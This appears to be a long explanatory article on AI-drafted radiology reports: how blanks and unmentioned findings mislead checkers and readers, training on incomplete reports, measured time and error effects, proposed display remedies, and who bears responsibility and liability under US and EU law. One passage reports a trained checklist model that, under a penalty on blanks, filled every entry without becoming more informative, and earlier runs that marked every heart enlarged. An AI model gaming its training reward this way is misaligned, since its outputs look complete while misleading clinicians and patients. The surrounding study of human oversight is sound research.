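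The checkers differed widely on sentences that correctly ruled out a finding the checklist did not mention. One checker accepted 1% of these sentences and another accepted 97%. Model size does not explain the difference, since three versions of Google's Gemma 3, from smallest to largest, accepted 1%, 91% and 56%.

Filling the blanks by entering every unmentioned finding as absent made the checkers agree, but only by hiding the cases that a check is supposed to catch. All but one of the checkers then accepted at least 97% of the correct negative sentences, but they also accepted between 90% and 97.5% of the incorrect ones, where the finding was present and the checklist had left it out.

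How blanks were treated also affected how much the checklist model seemed to improve. Vosoughi and colleagues trained the model by rewarding checklists that led one particular checker to the right verdict, then measured how much better its checklists distinguished images with a finding from images without it. When blanks were left as they were, the improvement was 3.8 percentage points with the checker used in training and 7.0 with an independent medical checker. When blanks were entered as absent, the improvements were 6.0 and 3.1 points. The checklists were the same each time, so a developer could make either checker show the larger improvement by choosing the format. Telling both checkers that an unlisted finding was absent did not remove their disagreement on the main set of images.

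The researchers also tried penalizing blanks during training. The model then listed all 12 findings every time but was not detectably better at telling images apart. Filled-in entries can be worthless even without this penalty, since two of the three earlier training runs, which did not use it, produced models that marked the heart as enlarged on every image.

These experiments involved no radiologists, and the checklists were poor even after training. The reference labels came from an automatic reading of old reports, and a similar test with everyday photographs found no comparable disagreement between checkers. The study is still good evidence that software has no natural way to interpret a blank. Somebody has to decide what a blank means, and one company's checker may not follow the same convention as another company's model.

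### Old reports are silent too

Most report-writing models are trained on radiologists' routine reports, which omit some findings. A radiologist checking the position of a breathing tube in intensive care may not mention that the heart is slightly enlarged, because the ward staff already know.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often radiology reports omit findings. Two radiologists reviewed radiographs from the CheXpert collection for three findings. The researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it was definitely or probably there, then checked whether the original report mentioned it.

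| Finding | Present on review, but not in the report | Report silent, but finding present on review |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

Reports left out an enlarged heart far more often than an effusion, but leaving out an effusion was more misleading. About one in five reports that did not mention an effusion came from a film that showed one, compared with one in 14 for an enlarged heart, because effusions were so common on these films. Someone reading an old report needs the second column, which shows how often an unmentioned finding was present, while training a model requires both columns.

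The 43.8% is a rough figure because, with only 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 61%. Counting a finding when only one of two radiologists saw it also raises the rate, since some of those findings were doubtful. An omission is not necessarily a mistake, because the report may have covered what the physician asked about.

The reason a report omits a finding makes no difference to a model in training. If developers treat unmentioned findings as absent, they teach the model that an enlarged heart on an intensive-care film is not worth reporting. Kobayashi and colleagues demonstrated the effect by deliberately deleting findings from reports. As they raised the share of deleted mentions from 10% to 30%, the sensitivity of a model trained in the usual way fell steadily.

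Their alternative treats the silent reports as unlabeled. For each image, a language model writes two versions of a draft, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it, and the model in training learns which to prefer. Let *M* be the average penalty for failing to prefer the version with the finding, *O* the average penalty for failing to prefer the version without it, and *a* the share of patients who really have the finding. The corrected loss is

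*a* × *M*(known positives) + *O*(all images) − *a* × *O*(known positives).

The middle term pushes the model toward omitting the finding on every image, including those that show it. The last term cancels the part of that push that comes from patients who have the finding. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an effusion and the reports mention it for 80 of them. Ordinary training counts the other 920 as having no effusion, although 20 of them do. The last term uses the estimated share of patients with an effusion, 10%, to cancel the effect of all 100 on the middle term. With 30% of mentions deleted, a model trained this way kept a sensitivity of 76% to 77%.

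The method assumes that reports omit a given finding at random, so that the mentioned cases look like the unmentioned ones. This assumption held well enough for effusion and atelectasis. It failed for cardiomegaly, the finding that reports omitted most often, probably because radiologists leave out the mild cases. For cardiomegaly, the correction recovered no more of the omitted findings than uncorrected training did.

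Other developers avoid the problem by changing the data. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *NV-Reason-CT* that one abdominal CT benchmark excludes unmentioned findings from scoring. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed negative statements from the reports used to train their CT model, because hospital templates insert many of them automatically. This improved the model's descriptions of abnormalities, but its drafts consist mainly of positive findings. The radiologist therefore has to add the negative findings without knowing which abnormalities the model checked for.

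### One voice for everything

A draft report makes these blanks harder to notice because it reads like a finished text. Suppose the draft for the breathless patient reads: "Consolidation in the right lower zone. No pneumothorax. Heart size at the upper limit of normal." The first sentence reports a finding, the second excludes one, and the third could be either. The draft does not mention effusion, and nothing in the paragraph marks the omission, whereas a list with a row for effusion would at least show an empty space.

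A radiologist changes "consolidation" to "consolidation or edema" in a draft report, adds a recommendation and signs. The draft's unedited sentence about pneumothorax is now the radiologist's own statement, but readers can't tell from it whether the radiologist searched the edges of both lungs or just had no reason to delete it.

An early test of this arrangement used Flamingo-CXR, a report-writing model from Google. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology*, asked 16 radiologists in India to correct the model's drafts. For each case, two other radiologists compared the corrected draft with the original human report without knowing which was which. The table covers the drafts that needed correction and gives the share of cases in which at least one of the two judged the draft as good as the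 original or better.

| Source of the images | Draft before correction | Draft after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in India | 63% | 80% |
| Intensive care in the United States | 54% | 66% |

Correction clearly helped, but "at least one of two" is a lenient standard, and preferences don't show how many errors a report contains. Tanno and colleagues also counted errors in the uncorrected drafts. On abnormal American films, the drafts averaged 0.29 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.10 in the original reports. On abnormal Indian films, the drafts averaged slightly fewer errors of all kinds than the originals (0.12 compared with 0.15).

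The counting method probably missed some omissions. The radiologists marked passages they disagreed with and chose a reason for each, such as a wrong finding, location or severity. They could mark a statement that wrongly said "no effusion", but had no passage to mark if the draft never mentioned the effusion. Even so, Tanno and colleagues report that the model often under-reported findings. They did not measure whether correcting a draft takes less time than writing a report.

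### Time saved in later studies

Later studies did measure time. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported from a draft with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported before drafts were available. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective study at three Chinese hospitals in which two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients, one with a draft and one without. Wang and colleagues tested their CT model with three junior and three mid-level radiologists at a hospital that had not supplied training data.

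| Study and task | Time without draft | Time with draft | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, radiographs | 189 s | 160 s | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues, chest radiographs | 148 s | 121 s | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues, chest CT, junior | 380 s | 272 s | 28% |
| Wang and colleagues, chest CT, mid-level | 539 s | 373 s | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, abdominal CT, junior | 467 s | 392 s | 16% |
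| Wang and colleagues, abdominal CT, mid-level | 443 s | 415 s | 6% |

The Northwestern figure of 29 seconds saved (plus or minus 21.5) comes from live clinical work, but the study was not randomized and the margin of error is wide. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the savings.

Drafts saved the least time on abdominal CT, where they improved the reports most. Senior radiologists who did not know which reports had used a draft rated the assisted abdominal reports about 11% more complete. Wang and colleagues explain that the drafts included findings such as small kidney cysts and bone lesions, which the radiologists then had to check. If that is right, a large time saving may mean either that the draft was accurate or that the reader checked little.

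Myronenko and colleagues report that their CT model halved reading and reporting time, a bigger saving than any of these. But the radiologists estimated the times themselves, and the other outcome was their own confidence. People may feel that a draft has saved them more work than it did, so this preliminary result is weak evidence about speed. The study did not measure missed findings.

### Errors caught and errors accepted

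The time a reader spends on a draft report is easy to log, but it is much harder to find out whether they removed its mistakes and added what it left out.

The best evidence from clinical practice comes from Northwestern. Reviewers rated 400 reports written with a model's draft and 400 written without one, not knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy or in the rate of omissions. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the assisted reports with an addendum, and 16 of the earlier, unassisted ones. They also edited the drafts rather than just signing them. The number of changed words equaled 31% of the draft's length in the median chest report and 63% in the median report for other body parts, though many edits may have concerned style.

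This is reassuring only about large effects. If 5% of ordinary reports omit something important, a study with 400 reports in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose to about 10%. Addenda record only mistakes that somebody noticed, and fewer than two reports in 1,000 had one. Reviewers also disagreed fairly often about which reports were flawed.

In the Chinese hospitals, experts scored the assisted reports higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12 out of 5) and for agreement with the experts' own reading. The scores also varied less, which suggests fewer very bad reports. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it, a safeguard that many departments could not provide. Bai and colleagues do not count the wrong statements that the junior radiologists accepted from the drafts or the omissions they repaired.

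Wang and colleagues give an example in which a draft report and a radiologist made up for each other's omissions. On a chest CT, the draft missed a small pouch in the windpipe, a radiologist working without the draft missed a tiny nodule, and the report that combined the two covered nearly everything. The researchers chose this case as an illustration. A study would have to report how often readers find what the draft leaves out, separately from how often they accept what it correctly includes.

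A 2026 systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a large study in which readers judged preliminary chest reports written entirely by AI. The AI report had missed a finding in 18.5% of the ratings, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports. If drafts miss findings about as often as radiologists do, their value depends on the two missing different findings and on radiologists still examining the images themselves.

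*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a radiologist checked 100 machine-written reports against the images for false and omitted findings. The radiologist found significant errors in 8 reports. Two weeks later, the same radiologist checked the reports again with the model's reasoning for each region of the image displayed, and found errors in 11, including the original 8. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds.

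The second look may have contributed as much as the reasoning to catching the three extra errors, since the session with reasoning always came last. Without an independent reference, the number of errors missed in both sessions is unknown. If the difference in median times is typical, the reasoning added about half an hour per 100 reports, or ten minutes for each additional error caught. The extra time could be worthwhile if it catches a missed cancer, but it would use up most of the 29 seconds per film that Northwestern's drafts saved.

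### The argument that silence is dangerous

The case for treating unmentioned findings as a safety problem has four premises:

1. Model outputs mix findings that the model has settled with findings it has not.
2. Readers direct their search partly by the output.
3. When the output does not make clear which findings are unsettled, readers fail to search for some of them.
4. Some of the findings they miss as a result harm patients.

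The conclusion is that unclear outputs harm some patients whom clear outputs would not. It depends on all four premises, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

The output is almost certain to leave out some findings. Vosoughi and colleagues' model skipped findings it was instructed to cover, Wang and colleagues' drafts mostly leave out negative findings, and the Northwestern flag is designed to ignore some pneumothoraces.

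The second premise has good but indirect support. In experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions, many radiologists followed them. Wang and colleagues infer from shorter times and fuller reports that drafts let radiologists shift effort from searching for abnormalities to verifying the suggested ones, as the premise claims, but they did not record where anyone looked. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms that the software had tagged normal, but those mammograms may also have been easier. Most of this evidence concerns what the output states, and a reader who follows a wrong mark on the left lung will not necessarily neglect a finding that the output never mentions.

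The third premise is the weakest. Testing it requires an experiment in which readers see the same model output with and without a clear statement of what it covers, and none of these studies ran one. Some of the evidence points the other way. Reports written with Wang and colleagues' drafts were more complete, and omissions did not rise detectably at Northwestern. Experienced radiologists go through a film in a fixed order, which may protect them whatever the screen shows. A novice, or a radiologist near the end of a long list, may be less protected.

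The fourth is true in general, since a missed pneumothorax can kill. But nobody has counted such harms in patients whose radiologist relied on an output that did not mention the finding. Many unmentioned findings are minor, and for others a later scan or the patient's symptoms will reveal the problem in time.

This example uses invented figures to illustrate how a radiologist could miss more findings if the third premise holds. Out of 1,000 images, 20 show a finding that the model never assessed. A radiologist reading alone has a sensitivity of 80% for it and misses 4. With an output that seems complete, the sensitivity falls to 60% and the radiologist misses 8, which is 4 more than when reading alone.

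A study that counted all misses together would easily overlook such a loss. Suppose another 100 of the images show findings that the model does assess, and its help raises the radiologist's sensitivity for those from 80% to 85%. The radiologist then misses five fewer of them, and total misses fall from 24 to 23. The study would correctly report a slight improvement, but a clearer output could have prevented the four extra misses without giving up the gain for the other five patients.

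This is also why the favorable studies are not conclusive. A study would need about 80 images with the unassessed finding in each condition to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 60%. If the finding appears on 2% of films, the study would need roughly 4,000 unselected films per condition, ten times the number that reviewers rated at Northwestern. A laboratory study could include more films with the finding, but its mix of cases would be unnatural.

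### "Not assessed" as an entry

The most direct remedy is to give every relevant finding an entry that says whether it is present, absent, left to the reader, or not assessed. The output for the breathless patient might read, "Consolidation present. Pneumothorax absent. Edema: left to the reader. Free air under the diaphragm: not assessed."

Two of these entries need no judgment by the model, because the manufacturer knows the model's scope and the software can detect when it has failed to process an image. In both cases, the software can use a fixed rule to write "not assessed", which is much safer than asking a language model to describe its own coverage. Findings that score just below the threshold need a second, lower threshold, so that any score between the two is reported as "uncertain" instead of left blank.

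In experiments with checklists, requiring an answer for every finding produced full checklists that were no more informative. Entering absences for findings the model had not mentioned let wrong negatives pass the check. The extra entry is useful only if it can be left without a claim, so report templates should not turn it into a default "no."

The main objection to listing unassessed findings on the screen is clutter. A model that covers 14 findings leaves hundreds unassessed, and a radiologist who sees the same long list on every film will soon stop reading it. It seems better to teach radiologists the model's fixed scope during their training, keep the list one click away, and use the screen for what changes from film to film, such as a failed image or a deferred finding. The screen should also show a finding outside the scope when the physician has asked about it. For example, if the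 physician asks about a perforated bowel and the model cannot detect free air, the radiologist should see that limitation next to the image.

### Links to evidence

Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose a second remedy, which is to link each statement to its evidence. The reader can then check a positive statement quickly and see when a claim has no evidence.

Linking sentences in a draft report to regions of the image helps much less with findings the draft omits, because an omitted finding has no sentence to link. A statement that a finding is absent often has no specific place on the image to link to either. For such a statement, a system could show at most which part of the image it examined and the threshold it used. Links could even make readers more likely to miss an omitted finding if they draw attention to the highlighted regions and away from the rest of the image.

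A link also does not prove that the source supports the statement. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had language models prepare radiology documents from simulated records, some of which contained a misleading statement. In those cases, 58% of the models' erroneous statements cited the misleading document. A reader who only checked that the citation existed would have approved them. The simulation used only text, but a highlighted skin fold on an image could mislead a reader in the same way.

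### Marks of authorship

The third remedy is to distinguish the model's words from the radiologist's. The draft could appear in grey, and each sentence would turn black when the radiologist edits or confirms it. Before signing, the radiologist would see if a sentence, such as one about pneumothorax, is still grey because it has not been edited or confirmed.

Northwestern's database stores the draft and the final report, which shows what the radiologist changed. But a log of edits can't show whether the radiologist verified an unchanged sentence or never read it. Only a separate confirmation can, and people click through confirmations when there are too many. A department could require one for a few statements that rule out dangerous findings, such as pneumothorax. Sanchez and colleagues' design similarly forces an answer only on serious findings where it predicts disagreement.

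Marking which sentences in a draft report came from the model may also change how radiologists read. In a small pilot study, radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file. If the marks were permanent, some radiologists might be reluctant to overrule the model, and others might be reluctant to leave any of its text unchanged.

Even so, a hospital has a good reason to keep both the draft and the final report. When a later scan reveals a missed finding, the hospital can check whether the draft had ruled the finding out, not mentioned it, or correctly reported it before the radiologist deleted it. Comparing a few hundred such cases with missed findings on similar films read without a draft would begin to show whether radiologists miss more findings when the draft doesn't mention them, the premise with the least evidence so far.

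## Who answers for a missed finding

A stored draft can help a hospital determine whether the model excluded a finding, deferred it or never assessed it. Deciding who should answer for the miss is harder, partly because people often confuse the several meanings of "responsible".

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The person or program that actually assessed the finding did the task. The accountable person has to explain what happened and put it right. Someone is blameworthy if they fell short of what others could reasonably expect of them, and legally liable if a court can order them to pay compensation. A hospital can assign accountability in advance by giving someone a duty, but blame and liability depend on what happened later.

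In ordinary practice, someone often has one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. A radiologist who never looks at the left lung is to blame for careless reading even if that lung is healthy and there is no harm to compensate. A head of department may have to account for a mistake by a temporary radiologist she has never met. A hospital often has to pay for an employee's negligence even though its managers did nothing wrong. A model can only do the task, so the other three kinds of responsibility always fall on people or organizations.

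Imagine three patients whose signed reports each leave out one finding that was on the radiograph.

| Missed finding | What the model did | What counts against the reader | What counts against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Wrongly excluded it | Accepted the exclusion without checking | The model was wrong, perhaps more often than the vendor claimed |
| Consolidation | Deferred it | Did not decide, or decided wrongly | The screen did not make the deferral plain |
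| Free air under the diaphragm | Never assessed it | Did not look, or looked and missed it | Someone implied that the software covered it |

The signing radiologist is accountable for all three reports, but the blame differs. For the pneumothorax, it depends on how reliable such exclusions are. In the earlier calculation for automatic normal reports, about one in 900 was wrong at health checks and one in six on a very sick ward. Relying on the software might therefore be defensible at a health check but reckless on the ward, provided the reader had some way of knowing that the error rates differed.

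The missed consolidation looks like an ordinary human error, because the decision was the reader's. But if the display showed the deferral only as a blank, the reader may not have known there was a decision to make, and much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the display. For the free air, the radiologist should have read the film as if there were no software. The radiologist's best excuse would be that someone had given the wrong impression of what the software covers, such as a trainer who told the department that it checks for "all critical findings."

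### The argument that the signer answers for everything

Many clinicians think the radiologist is responsible in all three cases. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people about AI in American and British radiology, most of them clinicians. Nearly all said that the clinician using the software has final responsibility for the patient's outcome. They typically meant whoever had signed the report, acted on it or made a decision with the tool. Some gave legal liability as the reason, while others mentioned professional norms, duties to patients or vendors' unwillingness to take responsibility. Their view can be set out as an argument with four premises:

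1. By signing, the radiologist adopts the whole report, whoever or whatever drafted it.
2. The radiologist had the image and could have looked for any finding, whatever the model's output.
3. A professional who had both the duty and the opportunity to prevent a miss must answer for it.
4. If the radiologist did not answer for a finding, nobody would.

Aristidou (2026), in *Reconfiguring work*, notes that in most jurisdictions radiologists remain legally responsible for diagnostic accuracy, for validating the report and for interpreting uncertain findings. This arrangement benefits patients, who have one person to ask about a missed finding.

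The fourth premise is about what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can properly answer for it. That is a good reason to name a responsible party in advance, but that party could equally be the hospital or the manufacturer. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second and third premises.

### Could the reader have prevented the miss?

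Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, though here it is the system's reputation that is protected, at the person's expense. Ganesh and colleagues see this risk for clinicians who take responsibility for outcomes without the necessary knowledge or control.

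One reply is that a radiologist has far more control than a passenger in an automated car, because the radiologist can see the image and was trained to read it without help. This is convincing when free air is plainly visible under the diaphragm, but not when noise-reduction software has smoothed away a faint lesion before anyone saw the image, since no amount of care would have revealed it. Beger and colleagues leave open what should happen when AI is wrong in a way the radiologist could not reasonably have caught. In those cases the second premise is false, and a vendor or hospital is a better candidate for blame.

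Another objection is that radiologists checking software under time pressure don't have a fair chance to find its mistakes. At their median speed in Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists read for about 34 hours for each cancer they found among the mammograms the software had tagged normal. It seems harsh to blame someone for a lapse in a check that so rarely finds a cancer, especially if the department bought the software to make reading faster.

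On liability, defenders of the argument can fairly answer that the law requires only ordinary care, so an understandable miss is not negligence. They can also say that a radiologist is free to slow down, but this is less convincing because the department usually sets the length of the worklist. A department that shortens reading times because it has AI should share accountability for what its readers then miss.

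The vendor's control over scope and threshold also makes responsibility harder to assign. In Plesner and colleagues' test of automatic reporting, lowering the sensitivity from 99% to 98% doubled the number of remarkable films cleared by mistake. A radiologist reading a single film can't change that number. In an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the experimental psychologist Michael Bernstein describes the threshold for triage as a trade-off that each practice has to weigh for itself.

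A vendor can reply that it disclosed the product's scope and error rates, and that the hospital chose to buy it. This moves responsibility to the hospital more than to the individual radiologist, who may have had no part in the purchase. A sensible division would make vendors and hospitals responsible for the error rates they choose, and readers responsible for the cases in front of them. These responsibilities overlap, since a wrongly excluded pneumothorax is both an individual case and one of the errors counted in the rate.

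The argument therefore supports holding the radiologist accountable for every miss in a signed report, but it does not show that the radiologist is to blame for each one or should be the only party to pay. The profession is divided on legal responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

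### What mock jurors decided

In American malpractice trials, jurors usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, so several researchers have tested how AI affects their judgment. Bernstein and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. The participants, 1,334 American adults according to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or cancer.

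The experiment had five conditions. In one, the radiologist used no AI. In the other four, the AI either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told how often the AI was wrong. They sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed than when both had missed it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing an abnormality that AI finds could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

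Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). The relevant rate is the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are false alarms) if the AI flagged the abnormality, and the false omission rate (the share of "clear" results that are wrong) if the AI missed it. The effusion model in the first section flagged 17 of 100 patients, 9 of them wrongly, and missed 2 effusions among the other 83, so its false discovery rate is 53% and its false omission rate is 2.4%. Jurors who hear that more than half of the flags are false alarms can see why a radiologist might reject one, and if they hear that only 2.4% of "clear" results are wrong, they may infer that an effusion the model missed was hard to see.

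Lawyers could dispute these rates at trial because they depend on how common the finding is, and each side could choose the population that suits its case. On the ward where half the patients have an effusion, the same model would flag 45 of 100 patients, only 5 of them wrongly. Its false discovery rate would be 11%, which would make rejecting a flag look much less reasonable.

### One reading or two

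In March 2026 Bernstein and colleagues published another experiment in *Nature Health*. In its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The physician wanted to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed in the brain much worse, so the patient first had a CT scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The physician gave the drug, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

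Half the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| | Single reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
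| Participants | 142 | 140 |
| Sided with the patient | 106 (74.7%) | 74 (52.9%) |

The difference is 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the share of participants who sided against the radiologist in the two-reading condition was nearly the same as in scenarios without AI. An initial reading without AI may therefore remove the extra penalty for contradicting a correct AI, though that share was still more than half.

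A radiologist who read twice had looked at the scan more often and had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, so participants may have rewarded diligence, independence or both. A third condition, with two readings after the AI's result, would help separate these explanations. The difference matters in practice because a second look takes time, whereas a department might be able to record an initial opinion with little extra effort.

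Fear of liability could also make radiologists too ready to agree with AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing has become too risky for them, and that patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. If radiologists at the eight American sites with clot alerts had never rejected a positive AI output, up to 17 more patients per 1,000 scans would have been diagnosed with a clot, some of them wrongly.

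### From a vignette to a verdict

Researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims settle out of court and leave no public record, and the rest take years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over a new imaging method came after more than 10 years of use for ultrasound, 8 for CT and 4 for MRI.

The participants in these vignette studies read a short text online, alone. They heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. In the 2026 experiment, they also did not have to decide whether the miss had caused the harm or how much money the patient should receive.

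Deliberation could change these results considerably. Suppose each of 12 jurors independently sides with the patient at the rate found in the experiment. At 74.7%, at least seven jurors would favor the patient before discussion in 94% of juries, compared with 47% of juries at 52.9%. If early majorities tend to win, the effect on verdicts could be about twice as large as the effect on individuals. But a good expert witness for either side might eliminate the difference.

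Hindsight is another problem, because knowing from the start that there was a bleed makes the miss look less excusable to participants. This happens in real trials too. The radiologist Leonard Berlin observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. A stored AI mark on the exact spot might make the miss look even less excusable, but the brain-bleed vignette told participants only that the AI had flagged the scan as abnormal.

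The vignettes also cover only some of the ways a handoff can fail. The condition in which the AI makes the same mistake as the radiologist resembles the wrongly excluded pneumothorax. No condition includes a finding that the model deferred or never assessed, so it is unknown whether jurors would blame a radiologist more for missing something the software had explicitly left to the radiologist. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether reading twice protects the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

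### Doctors as judges of other doctors

Countries that rely on expert judgment instead of juries might treat disagreement with AI differently. German courts, for example, routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared the judgments of 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The vignette was about a chemotherapy dose, not an image. AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7.

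| Dose given | AI's advice | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all three groups, the same dose received a higher average rating when the physician had followed the AI, although two of the six differences could easily be due to chance. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which surveyed 2,000 adults. German physicians rated the fictional doctor more favorably than laypeople did in every version, but they too rated a nonstandard dose lower when it went against the AI's advice. Replacing jurors with medical experts might therefore lower the overall risk of liability without removing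 the penalty for disagreeing with AI. The physicians came from only four academic hospitals, and radiologists judging a visible bleed might respond differently.

### Malpractice law and product law

Tacconelli and colleagues explain that in both the United States and Germany, a patient suing for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed them proper care, failed to provide it and injured them as a result. American law holds physicians to this standard whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC, and no federal statute assigns a share of responsibility to an AI system. Hospitals may also be liable. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall and a co-author of the mock-jury studies, told AJMC that software companies "do not typically have much exposure in these instances."

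This is partly because the FDA clears software for a stated intended use, which usually leaves the final decision with a clinician. Its regulation for software that marks suspicious areas on an image, for example, specifies that the device is not intended to replace review by a qualified radiologist. That wording does not decide a malpractice case, but a vendor can use it to argue that the reader should have examined the whole image anyway. The argument is strong if the missed finding is free air that the model was never built to detect, but weaker if it is a pneumothorax that the model's output listed as absent, because that output encourages the reader to rely on it.

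A patient who sues the manufacturer also faces the obstacle that a radiologist's decision came between the software and the treatment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, adds that the cause of an error can be hard to establish when nobody can explain how the model reached its output. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, described courts as seemingly reluctant to hold developers liable.

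The European Union is making claims against manufacturers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it when it seems likely.

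Under these rules, a wrongly excluded finding will not automatically count as a defect, since no model is perfect. But courts will consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. A manufacturer could therefore face legal problems if its screen shows a deferral and an absent finding the same way.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the list of what the overseer must be able to do. Several items correspond closely to the three missed findings:

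- Understanding the system's capacities and limitations would tell a radiologist that free air is outside its scope.
- Interpreting the output correctly includes recognizing that the model has deferred consolidation.
- Staying aware of automation bias, and being free to override the output, are the safeguards against a wrongly excluded pneumothorax.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who had studied the model's accuracy beforehand still combined its output badly with their own judgment. Article 14 requires all of these protections only "as appropriate and proportionate," which leaves manufacturers some room to decide how much help the overseer needs.

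The requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it postponed the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe, a trade body for manufacturers, had campaigned unsuccessfully to have the requirements implemented through the existing medical device rules, as its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes. They will apply to devices directly, alongside those rules.

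Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which for some systems could mean monitoring and audits instead of a radiologist's signature on every report. Some commenters on Beger and colleagues' work believed that the Act already makes a signature mandatory, but Article 14 contains no such requirement. National rules can be stricter. The UK, for example, requires a human signature, which currently rules out autonomous reporting.

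If the law allows software to issue a report alone, the first two premises of the argument about signing no longer apply, because no radiologist has adopted the report or seen the image. Several American radiologists whom Ganesh and colleagues interviewed said they would have to look to the car industry to see how liability would then work. The hospital and the manufacturer would be the obvious parties to answer for a miss, and they would need to agree on their shares of the liability before the software is used on the first patient.

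### What hospitals do

Ganesh and colleagues interviewed people at 15 institutions between March 2024 and March 2025. Most of the American participants worked at academic medical centers, which usually have more resources than other hospitals, so the situation elsewhere may well be worse. One American physicist called AI "the Wild West in medicine" and described a hospital that was still writing its first governance policy.

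Motivated staff had often started the committees that did exist, sometimes as unpaid extra work. The committees disagreed about their role. Some could refuse a product, while others mostly asked for better documentation, partly because they feared clinicians would otherwise bypass them. Some hospitals first ran new software in "shadow mode," in which it processes real images in the background while staff collect data on its performance. But some vendors were reluctant to offer a trial period, and British procurement rules made it hard for hospitals to compare products on their own images.

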